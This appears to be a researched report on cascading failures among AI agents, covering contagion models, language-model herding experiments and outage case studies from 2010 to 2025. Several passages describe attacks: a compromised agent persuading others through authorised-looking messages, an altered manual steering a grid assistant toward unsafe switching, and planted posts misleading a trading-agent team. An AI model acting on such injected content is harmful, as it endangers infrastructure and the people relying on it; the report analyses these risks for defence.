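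If agents defer to one another equally in all conditions, their deference only multiplies existing risk. Independent losses still average out in a large fleet, so the worst outcomes stay close to the average. If agents defer more under stress, the worst outcomes can be well above the average, even in a large fleet. Suppose each agent's own loss averages 1 in all conditions, and $\lambda$ is 0.1 for 97% of the time and 0.6 for the other 3%. The fleet then loses 1.11 per agent in calm conditions and 2.5 under stress. The overall average is 1.15, but the expected shortfall is 1.94, however large the fleet is.

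Nagaraj and Lee emphasize that this happens even if every agent runs a different model, with no common prompts or tools. The agents still share an environment, and stress in that environment makes them all more deferential at the same time. This common shock acts through the agents' behaviour rather than their software, so replacing the software doesn't remove it. Separating the agents into groups that respond only to their own members helps more. In their simulation, 16 groups removed about 80% of the excess over the average loss, and 64 groups removed about 90%. But this requires the groups to come under stress at different times, and a market panic or a heatwave would affect them all.

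Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether AI agents defer more under stress. They propose repeating earlier herding experiments with less time, poorer information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If deference does not rise, this particular result does not matter in practice. The nearest evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) cites research in which conformity increased with uncertainty, which would fit the conjecture. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), however, agents conformed 80–88% of the time whether the pressure came from a casual remark or an executive order, so they may have little room to defer more.

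Agents can also counteract one another, a case that the theorem leaves out. A $\lambda$ of −0.5 would reduce the average loss by a third. In the simple market model in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), stressful episodes last an average of 6.3 periods when traders follow the last price move and 1.2 when they oppose it. Volatility and trading volume are the same in both markets, so a regulator who watches only those figures couldn't tell the two markets apart.

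### Messages as a second channel

An attacker who controls one agent can also use it to persuade others. The compromised agent sends a request that looks authorised, and the receiving agent carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. Software isolation doesn't stop this, because the attacker doesn't need to exploit a second software flaw.

Suppose a compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through shared software and 0.4 others through messages. Each channel alone is below 1, the threshold for a large outbreak. Together they give a branching ratio of 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. A security team that checked only the software would wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe.

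The two numbers can be added only if a persuaded agent then spreads the compromise through both channels. If it can pass on only the message, the threshold depends on the larger number, 0.8, and there is no large outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee think the numbers can usually be added where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action may itself be writing to files that other agents read. They advise supervisors to use the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

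Isolating software also does little if an outbreak can sustain itself through messages alone. If messages have a branching ratio of 1.5, an outbreak can reach at least 58% of the fleet, no matter how many segments the software is divided into. Lowering that ratio requires other measures, such as limiting which agents may contact one another or ensuring that a request from another agent never carries a human user's authority.

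Persuasion between agents can also increase the number that will act harmfully when a common shock arrives. If 5% of the fleet is exposed at first, the exposed share grows to 17% at a branching ratio of 0.8 and to 44% at a ratio of 1.2. Halving the initial share to 2.5% lowers the final share to 10% at a ratio of 0.8, but only to 39% at 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, a company therefore gains much more by restricting contact between agents than by reducing the initial exposure.

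These calculations assume that the number of links per agent stays fixed as the fleet grows, which is wrong for a forum where every agent reads every post. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) defines the branching ratio as the number of agents that read a message times the chance that each one follows it and passes it on. With a 1% chance, the ratio is 1 in a forum of 101 agents and 10 in a forum of 1,001. By the paper's calculation, even the most resistant model it covers would cross the threshold in a forum of more than ten agents. It also points out that agents that are working correctly can spread harm if they act on false information that a compromised agent posted. Defences that only look for compromised agents would miss this.

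### Failures that cluster in time

The models so far give the final size of an outbreak but not its speed. Nagaraj and Lee add time with a Hawkes process, in which each failure temporarily raises the rate of further failures. For a single type of failure, the rate at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = \mu + \eta\sum_{t_i<t} g(t-t_i),$$

where $\mu$ is the rate of spontaneous failures, the $t_i$ are the times of past failures, and $g$ describes how the effect of each one fades. The function $g$ has a total area of 1, so $\eta$ is the branching ratio. If it is below 1, the long-run average rate is

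$$\frac{\mu}{1-\eta}.$$

Let $\eta$ be the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. A fleet with one spontaneous failure a week then averages five failures a week in total if $\eta = 0.8$, and 20 if $\eta = 0.95$. If $\eta$ is 1 or more, there is no stable failure rate. When agents differ, a matrix replaces $\eta$, and the rate is stable only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1.

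In the percolation model an agent can fail only once, but in this process it can fail again, as transmission lines do in utilities' outage records. The average size of a cascade depends only on $\eta$, while $g$ sets its speed and therefore how long engineers have to step in.

Records of past failures may not show what caused them. A burst of failures could mean that agents infected one another, that they all received a bad update, or that they reacted to each other's behaviour. Nagaraj and Lee say fleet-wide totals can't distinguish between these explanations without strong assumptions. An operator could learn more by changing which agents can contact one another and seeing whether the bursts shrink.

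### A compromised vendor and its banks

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates a common shock and two kinds of contagion among 60 AI vendors and 220 banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The simulation starts when an attacker compromises one vendor. Each day, the compromise has a 10% chance of spreading to any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, and each affected vendor has an 18% chance of ending its own compromise by installing a patch. Banks that rely on affected vendors gradually lose the ability to operate normally. Badly impaired banks then pass losses to other banks through the debts between them, and a bank defaults when these losses use up too much of its capital.

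| Vendor first compromised | Most banks impaired at once | Banks that default | Average loss, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly critical | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Moderately critical | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Least critical | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The most critical vendor served 194 of the 220 banks. When Leytes instead compromised ten of the least critical vendors at once, only about 27 banks were impaired and there was almost no loss. In this simulation, the concentration of customers mattered more than the number of compromised vendors. Doubling the time that vendors took to install patches also raised the average loss from compromising a highly critical vendor by 45%.

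The least convincing step is the first. A vendor shares at least one bank with 41 others on average, so Leytes calculates that one compromised vendor infects

$$\frac{0.10 \times 41}{0.18} \approx 22.8$$

others. This formula counts repeated infections of the same vendor. Without them the number is about 16, which is still very high. It results from assuming that a compromise can jump between any two companies with a customer in common, although they may have no technical connection. The daily chance of a jump would have to be below about 0.4% for the formula to give a ratio under 1. A large common shock doesn't need any such jumps, however, because the biggest vendor already serves most of the banks.

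Leytes generated all the data artificially and warns against reading any of the figures as a forecast for a real institution.

### From banks to power grids

There is less research on critical infrastructure. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency (2026) surveyed 226 sources for *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). Of these, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 with failures spreading between systems. They conclude that AI "plausibly introduces new coupling pathways" and describe the evidence as sparse. These counts measure what researchers have studied, which may differ from what happens most often.

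The main example from Thapa and colleagues is an AI assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker alters a manual or vendor advisory that the assistant reads. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks normal, and an engineer under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery. Because the failure passes through a person, its chance of spreading depends on whether the engineer has the time and means to check the recommendation. Thapa and colleagues also warn that AI systems meant to protect neighbouring equipment could reinforce each other's reactions, as the identical battery controllers did.

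Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) take a less mathematical approach in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* and write out scenarios. In one, trading agents in a smart grid follow one another and make electricity prices volatile. Such scenarios can include details that equations leave out, but they don't show how strong an effect would be or when it would stop.

### Real networks of agents

Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents are linked at random, but they expect other networks to have a threshold too, at a different value. The networks that researchers have mapped are far from random. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) describes 626 agents with an average of five links each. The giant component contained 66% of the agents, compared with the 99% expected in a random network with the same number of agents and links. Two agents linked to the same third agent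 were linked to each other about 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% in the random network. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, had an average of 19 links, a median of 5 and a maximum of 16,879.

Hubs like these make contagion much easier. Take a fleet in which 99% of agents have 3 links and 1% have 103, so the average is still four. A link is now quite likely to lead to a hub, which can pass the compromise along 102 other links. An agent reached through a link has about 28 further links on average, compared with four in the purely random network. At a 20% chance of transmission, the branching ratio is about 5.6 instead of 0.8, and a large outbreak reaches about 21% of the fleet. The chance of transmission would have to be below 3.6% to prevent a large outbreak. But a defender could protect this fleet by securing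 only the 1% of agents that are hubs.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents adopted a claim and found that adoption rose steeply once enough peers endorsed it. This pattern is closer to a threshold, and it conflicts with another assumption, that each link transmits independently of the others. Claims also spread further in clustered networks than in random ones. With a threshold like this, a single false message usually doesn't spread, so a test with one compromised agent could make a fleet look much safer than it is.

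Agents may also share an owner. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. One person's faulty instructions could affect dozens of agents even if they ran on different models. Moltbook is a social site, not infrastructure, but a utility or bank that sets up many agents from one template would also make them depend on a single set of instructions.

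### What nobody has measured

Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters in all their examples and call calibration the central open problem. The probability of a common shock is the hardest to estimate, because a fleet's whole history may contain one such event or none. With a loss of 100 per agent, the floor is 2 if that probability is 0.1% and 100 if it is 5%, and a few years without a shock would be consistent with either probability. Nagaraj and Lee recommend testing a range of assumed values instead of relying on one estimate.

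Financial data don't yet provide the missing evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews research on AI trading agents and finds no study that measures herding in live trading or records coordination between firms in a live market. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) uses real data from 809 US financial institutions to argue that AI is making banks "algorithmically coupled". The evidence is that banks tended to be more profitable when similar banks mentioned generative AI in their regulatory filings. That could reflect banks learning from one another, and it doesn't show that their AI systems would fail together.

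Researchers can more easily measure how likely one agent is to pass an error to another and how much agents follow their peers, because they can test both in a laboratory without waiting for a fleet to fail.

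## Do AI agents pass on errors and follow one another in experiments?

Economists measure herding by giving traders private hints about an asset's value, showing them what other traders have done, and recording which of the two they act on. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran such an experiment with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. Hansen and Lee repeated it with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). The models followed their own hints in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals.

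The models bought or sold regardless of the hint in 0–9% of decisions, compared with 12–19% for the professionals (the paper rounds this to about 20%). Economists call such a decision an information cascade, which is different from a cascading failure. A run of these decisions can still push a price far from the asset's true value.

### How the experiment worked

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a white signal, which suggests 100, or a blue one, which suggests 0, and the signal is right 70% of the time. In each period, all the traders decide what they would do if they saw white and if they saw blue. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and an automated market maker adjusts the price. Hansen and Lee ran four sessions of eight periods with each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

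In one version, everyone knows that news has changed the asset's value. The price already reflects the information in past trades, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of news and that most trades are random, so the price reacts too weakly to past trades. Traders who receive a signal know that there is news, and they can profit by following the crowd.

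| Decision | Professionals, news certain | Models, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Buy or sell whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade, whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of both signals | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

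Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals ignored their signals to follow the majority in only about 5–6% of decisions, and the models never did. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 did so in only 37%, less often than the professionals.

### Why the models didn't follow the crowd

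Most of the models ignored what other traders had done. They valued the asset at 70 on a white signal, which meant a 70% chance that it was worth 100, and at 30 on a blue one. In one session with uncertain news, the price was 62 after four buys and one sale. Claude 3.7 would have sold on a blue signal because it valued the asset at 30. A trader who took the earlier trades into account would have valued it at 83 on the same signal and bought.

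To see when following pays, consider the odds that the asset is worth 100. An informed trader should multiply these odds by about 2.26 for each past purchase, while the market maker multiplies them by only 1.17. A blue signal divides the trader's odds by 2.33. If there have been $n$ more purchases than sales, a trader with a blue signal should still buy when

$$\frac{2.26^{\,n}}{2.33} > 1.17^{\,n},$$

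which is true once purchases lead by two.

The same mistake explains most of the models' other decisions. When news is certain, one purchase raises the price to 70 and a second raises it to 84. If a model never values the asset above 70, its valuation gives it no reason to buy at 70 and a reason to sell at 84, whichever signal it receives. When news is uncertain, the price passes 70 only if purchases outnumber sales by six, so the mistake rarely changes a decision. The rise from 61% to 97% therefore doesn't mean the models reasoned better.

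The models' written explanations support this account. In about 63% of them, the model calculated the asset's value from the signal alone. The share was 99% for the two Claude models but only 4% for Llama 3. Hansen and Lee caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

The models would have done better to follow the crowd in 37% of their decisions under uncertain news, but they did not follow it in any of those cases. Their independence was therefore partly a failure to learn from others, and it may not last as models improve. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, a 2026 study of prediction markets, treats it as an open question how well agents can infer other traders' private information from their orders.

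### What happens when agents know that following pays

When Hansen and Lee told some models to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firms' profits, the models' decisions stayed close to those in the main experiment. With the stakes raised to a million pounds per unit of play money, the models herded in only 0.4% of decisions.

The models changed their behaviour when the prompt told them in which cases theory favoured following the crowd. Under uncertain news, herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions, and the share in which they followed their own signals fell from 97% to 19%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units, but its standard deviation also rose, from 6.5 to 14.2. Hansen and Lee use this prompt as a stand-in for the tuning that financial firms would probably do. The share of peers' behaviour that an agent adopts, and therefore the multiplier $1/(1-\lambda)$,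 would then depend on the firm's instructions as well as on the model.

Opportunities for profitable herding also increased, from 37% of decisions to 82%. A likely reason is a reinforcing loop in which agents who follow a majority enlarge it, giving the next trader more reason to follow.

Such a herd can start in the wrong direction. Following pays once one side leads by two trades, and each signal is wrong 30% of the time. If all traders are informed and follow their signals until then, the chance that the wrong side takes this lead first is

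$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2} \approx 0.16.$$

In a 2026 version of the paper, Hansen and Lee used the decisions from their experiments to simulate markets over 100 periods. With the agents that herded when appropriate, the typical market reached the true value faster than with the original agents or the professionals. But the average error never fell to zero, because some herds formed around a wrong signal. At the end, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of the markets, but in the worst market it was off by 99.99. A firm that tested its agents on typical days would prefer the ones that herd, and would probably miss the rare market in which they fail completely.

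### Acting alike without copying

Agents can also make the same mistake without following one another. Hansen and Lee tested this by varying the colours of the signals. Under uncertain news, the models followed their signals in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in 51% when the colours were reversed.

Claude 3.5 always bought on bad news and sold on good, although the instructions stated what each colour meant. Llama 3 sometimes bought on either signal. Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro mostly traded correctly. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5, they would all have traded in the wrong direction at once, a common-mode failure that measuring herding alone would not detect.

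Real traders may also receive the same signal. In comments at a Dallas Fed conference, the economist Haoyang Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to an AI is public, and asked what would count as private. Hansen and Lee's experiment drew each trader's signal separately, so the errors could average out. If all the traders follow one news report that is right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong 30% of the time.

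*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* provides some evidence for this concern. In its simulated market, acting alike kept prices closer to the asset's true value, but it became harmful when the agents shared misinformation.

Liu also questioned the comparison with people. The professionals took part before 2009, and behaviour may have changed since. AI companies hire finance experts to help train their models, so explicit instruction may have taught the models not to herd. In that case, different training could reverse the result.

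### Other tests of following

Experiments outside this trading game often find more conformity. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a test in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments in which groups of GPT, Claude and Llama models tended to adopt the majority view. Such groups can reach a consensus even without objective information about which option is better.

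These results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's, because an agent can read an opinion directly from a rating but has to infer it from a list of trades. The agents in the trading game also had their own signals to rely on. An agent with no measurements of its own, such as one that receives only other agents' summaries of a power grid's condition, may therefore be more likely to follow the others, though no experiment described here has tested this.

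Studies of whole markets differ on whether AI traders create bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders did not reliably reproduce the large bubbles seen among people. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites laboratory markets in which GPT agents produced bubble-like swings, and a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and became self-fulfilling. Hansen and Lee mention a 2025 study by Muntoni that found that prices were steadier with AI traders than with human ones, though the result depended on the prompts and the models' randomness settings.

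Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models and found a wide range of behaviour. Markets that mixed models could swing widely without any outside shock, and agents that maximised their own profit could make prices more volatile.

The type of AI also affects how agents behave together. According to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, researchers compared language models with reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Some of the reinforcement learning systems acted together in ways that resembled a bank run, partly because earlier losses had taught them to avoid risk. The language models coordinated less, but their responses were more variable and harder to predict.

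*Ex Machina* uses a model of investors withdrawing from a fund to show why such coordination matters. If the fund's condition is clearly good or clearly bad, investors' choices are easy to predict. If it is in between, either all of them or none of them may withdraw, so a small change in what they expect of one another can decide whether there is a run.

### Errors passed along a chain

When agents divide up a task, one agent can build on another's mistake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that early errors in long plans compound over every later step. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, a 100-step task has only a 37% chance of finishing without one. A second agent that catches 80% of errors raises that chance to 82%. If the second agent shares the first's blind spots and catches only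 40%, the chance is 55%.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how a false belief moves through a team of trading agents. One analyst agent read social media, another read the news, and a third studied the company's finances. A coordinator combined their views into a trading decision, which passed through a risk check. All the agents used the model gpt-4o-mini and traded Apple shares using historical data from November 2021.

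The researchers added misleading negative posts to the social media feed and compared the agents' forecasts with those from runs without the posts. As planted posts rose from 15% to 75% of the posts the analyst read, its forecasts became steadily more negative. The coordinator's forecasts shifted only 42–53% as much, because the other two analysts still had reliable information.

The study also compared this team with one that had two coordinators and with a single agent that read all three sources itself. The forecast shifts below are on the study's own scale, and the losses are in percentage points of return over the month, averaged over five runs.

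| Share of posts planted | Single agent: shift / loss | One coordinator: shift / loss | Two coordinators: shift / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.15 / 5.2 | 0.41 / 0.6 | 0.28 / 0.3 |
| 30% | 1.36 / 5.6 | 0.54 / 3.2 | 0.35 / 1.4 |
| 45% | 1.42 / 5.7 | 0.54 / 3.6 | 0.47 / 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.49 / 6.2 | 0.64 / 4.3 | 0.50 / 2.4 |
| 75% | 1.39 / 5.4 | 0.59 / 4.4 | 0.48 / 1.4 |

The single agent did worst at every level, although it had the same news and financial data as the teams. Keeping the sources separate seems to have helped, since two of the team's three analysts never saw the false posts. The benefit would probably shrink if all three analysts relied on the same false source.

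But teams don't always reduce errors. When the planted posts were randomly positive or negative, the analyst's forecasts shifted only slightly, but the coordinator's shifted 18–65% more. Both shifts were small, and with only five runs they may be partly chance. If they are real, the same team can weaken a strong false signal and amplify a weak one. In a longer chain of four steps, halving an error at each step would leave 6% of it, while enlarging it by 30% at each step would nearly triple it.

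The forecast shifts are stronger evidence than the financial losses. An agent that becomes too pessimistic loses money when a share price rises but may gain when it falls, so another month could have produced different losses. Sua and colleagues argue that testing more shares or months would make the estimates more precise without changing their conclusion about how false beliefs spread, but they tested only one share in one month. They also assumed that the false posts would reach the analyst, so they didn't measure how likely such an attack is to succeed.

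An error that moves along a chain reaches a limited number of agents. Sua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single malicious input spread exponentially through a large population of agents that could process images. This spread is closer to the contagion models, in which each compromised agent can compromise several others.

### From trading games to infrastructure

Hansen and Lee's sessions had only eight agents each, too few to show whether a cascade would keep growing in a population of thousands. Their main result held when sessions ran for 20 periods instead of eight, with the models still never herding. It also held in a test with ten sessions instead of four, where the models herded in only 0.3% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 66%.

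The models are also old. The five used by Hansen and Lee and by Sua and colleagues came out in 2024 or early 2025. Claude 3.5 failed completely when the colours were reversed, but Claude 3.7 coped, so a single new version can change a result. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they may also be better at recognising when following others is advantageous.

None of these experiments included a physical system. In Sua and colleagues' test, the agents' trades couldn't affect the historical prices, so there was no feedback loop. Hansen and Lee's agents moved the price, but a bad trade couldn't overload a power line or disconnect a generator. An infrastructure test would have to connect agents to a realistic simulator and measure how quickly and how far errors spread.

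It would also have to include errors that take a long time to notice. Reid and colleagues point out that AI agents do well in software engineering partly because programs can check the results and mistakes show up quickly. When an agent restarts a server, engineers can soon see whether the server works. If an agent underestimates how much reserve power a region needs next winter, nobody may notice until the first cold week, and by then other agents may have scheduled maintenance based on its forecast.

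## What have real failures of automated infrastructure shown?

Operators and regulators have published detailed timelines of some outages. In the five cases below, from 2010 to 2025, fairly simple automation caused most of the damage. Two of the cases directly involved machine learning, and neither of those began with a model producing a wrong output.

### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then rebounded within minutes. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released that September by staff of the US share and futures regulators (the SEC and the CFTC), traced the crash to one trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion in all. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous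 minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule makes sense if high volume means many buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that in 14 seconds these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

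If each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times in the next minute, volume rises by $k$ and the program sells another $0.09k$ contracts. Once $k$ passes about 11, each sale causes more than one further sale, so the program speeds up even if no new buyer has arrived.

The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 pm. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders for the futures had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

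The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It finished within about 20 minutes of starting, so it was still selling while the price recovered. The loop and the lack of buyers therefore explain the depth of the fall better than the size of the order. The program followed a fixed rule and did not learn.

### Data centres leave the grid, 10 July 2024

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls cut the power and then tried to reconnect, three times at each end, in case the fault had cleared. The fault persisted, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated and described the sequence in its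 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

The data centres had switched themselves to backup power to protect their computers; utility equipment had not disconnected them. Many data centres return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some also count voltage dips. At a typical setting, three dips within a minute switch a data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

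At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts disconnected from the grid. It stayed disconnected for hours, although the three dips had lasted a sixth of a second in total. If the line had tried to reconnect only once, there would have been only two dips.

The grid handled the disturbance easily. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes, and operators switched off equipment that was raising the voltage. Many data centres had disconnected in response to the same signal, but this didn't cause a significant number of others to disconnect.

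On 22 July 2026, another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia failed, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. With less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. The same loop caused the Iberian blackout, except that generators disconnected there instead of consumers. In Virginia, the second wave was 37% as large as the first, so the loop was well short of sustaining itself in that morning's conditions. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The net loss of demand was about 3,800 megawatts, PJM's largest of this kind, compared with about 1,500 in July 2024 and again in February 2025.

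Data centres could disconnect from the grid so readily because NERC's reliability standards didn't apply to them. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable rules by 31 December. PJM doesn't expect the most relevant rules, on how large a disturbance a data centre must stay connected through, until 2027. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect too early for much the same reason, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. NERC (2026) describes cryptocurrency mines behaving similarly to data centres.

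The most important control in this incident was a counter. AI was involved as electrical load, and NERC doesn't say what share of the lost demand was running AI.

### The Amazon Web Services outage, 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and many of its own services rely on its database service, DynamoDB. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB's address.

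The addresses are in DNS, the system that translates names on the internet into numerical addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of addresses. Three others, the Enactors, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that the system still works if one of them fails. In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company blames a race condition, a fault that appears only when programs happen to act in an unlucky order:

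1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then met unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service.

Engineers had to repair the empty record because the automation couldn't. They finished at 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began, but the outage continued for almost 12 more hours.

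AWS manages its physical servers through a program that holds a temporary "lease" on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it. During the outage, many leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all at once. This took so long that attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it works like a retry storm. Servers that were already running kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones. AWS had no established procedure for this failure. At 4:14 am, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 the program had restored the leases.

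That recovery led to another problem because new servers needed network settings, and a backlog of these had built up. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The system removed them, restored them when they next passed a check, and removed them again. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers ended the loop at 9:36 am by turning off the failover.

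AWS counts the outage as over at 2:20 pm, but some customers of Redshift, its data-analysis service, had to wait until 4:05 the next morning. The outage mostly affected one region, Northern Virginia, but a defect in Redshift made it look up users there, so some customers elsewhere in the world couldn't use it for about an hour and a half. AWS attributes none of this to AI, but SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists the AI products ChatGPT and Perplexity among the services affected. Afterwards AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

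### The Cloudflare outage, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and sells protection against bots. To detect bots, a machine-learning model scores each request that passes through Cloudflare's network. The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits it uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines, because bots change tactics quickly.

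At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file started returning duplicate rows. The software on each machine had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit and the software crashed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages, as Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day. (Cloudflare also describes the file as twice its usual size, which on its own wouldn't take 60 features past 200.)

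Only part of the database had received the change at first, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This made the engineers suspect an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page also went down. That page runs on another company's equipment and had failed by coincidence. The engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Everything was back to normal at 17:06.

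Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, but this did not prevent the failure because both read the same file. The newer version crashed. The older one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

A reinforcing loop appeared only during the recovery. After the engineers replaced the file, a backlog of people logging in, many of them retrying, overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard. The overload lasted 50 minutes, until the engineers added capacity. The wider outage affected companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes, which monitors internet performance.

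The bot detector needed fresh data, which gave Cloudflare a reason to build a channel that reached every machine within minutes. The bad file went through that channel. The failure did not start with a misjudgement by the detector.

### Driverless cars in the San Francisco power cut, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

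This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual and the answers slowed. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day. Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

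A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute. Waits stay short if 9 arrive each minute, but if 12 arrive, 60 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the newest request will take six minutes to answer. Waymo's procedure had coped with smaller power cuts, but that didn't show how close it was to its limit.

There was probably a reinforcing loop in which stopped cars made the streets more chaotic, and the chaos caused other cars to stop and request help. Waymo has confirmed that stopped cars added to the chaos, but no published figures measure the effect of that chaos on other cars.

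*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

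One car blocked the way at the substation where the outage began, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more crews. This happened soon after 2 pm, well before the surge in requests, and the city doesn't claim that the blockage prolonged the power cut.

Human approval usually loosens coupling, but here it did harm because a car waiting for approval in a junction obstructs traffic. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region reduces the load on remote workers, but a mistake gives every car in the region the same wrong information.

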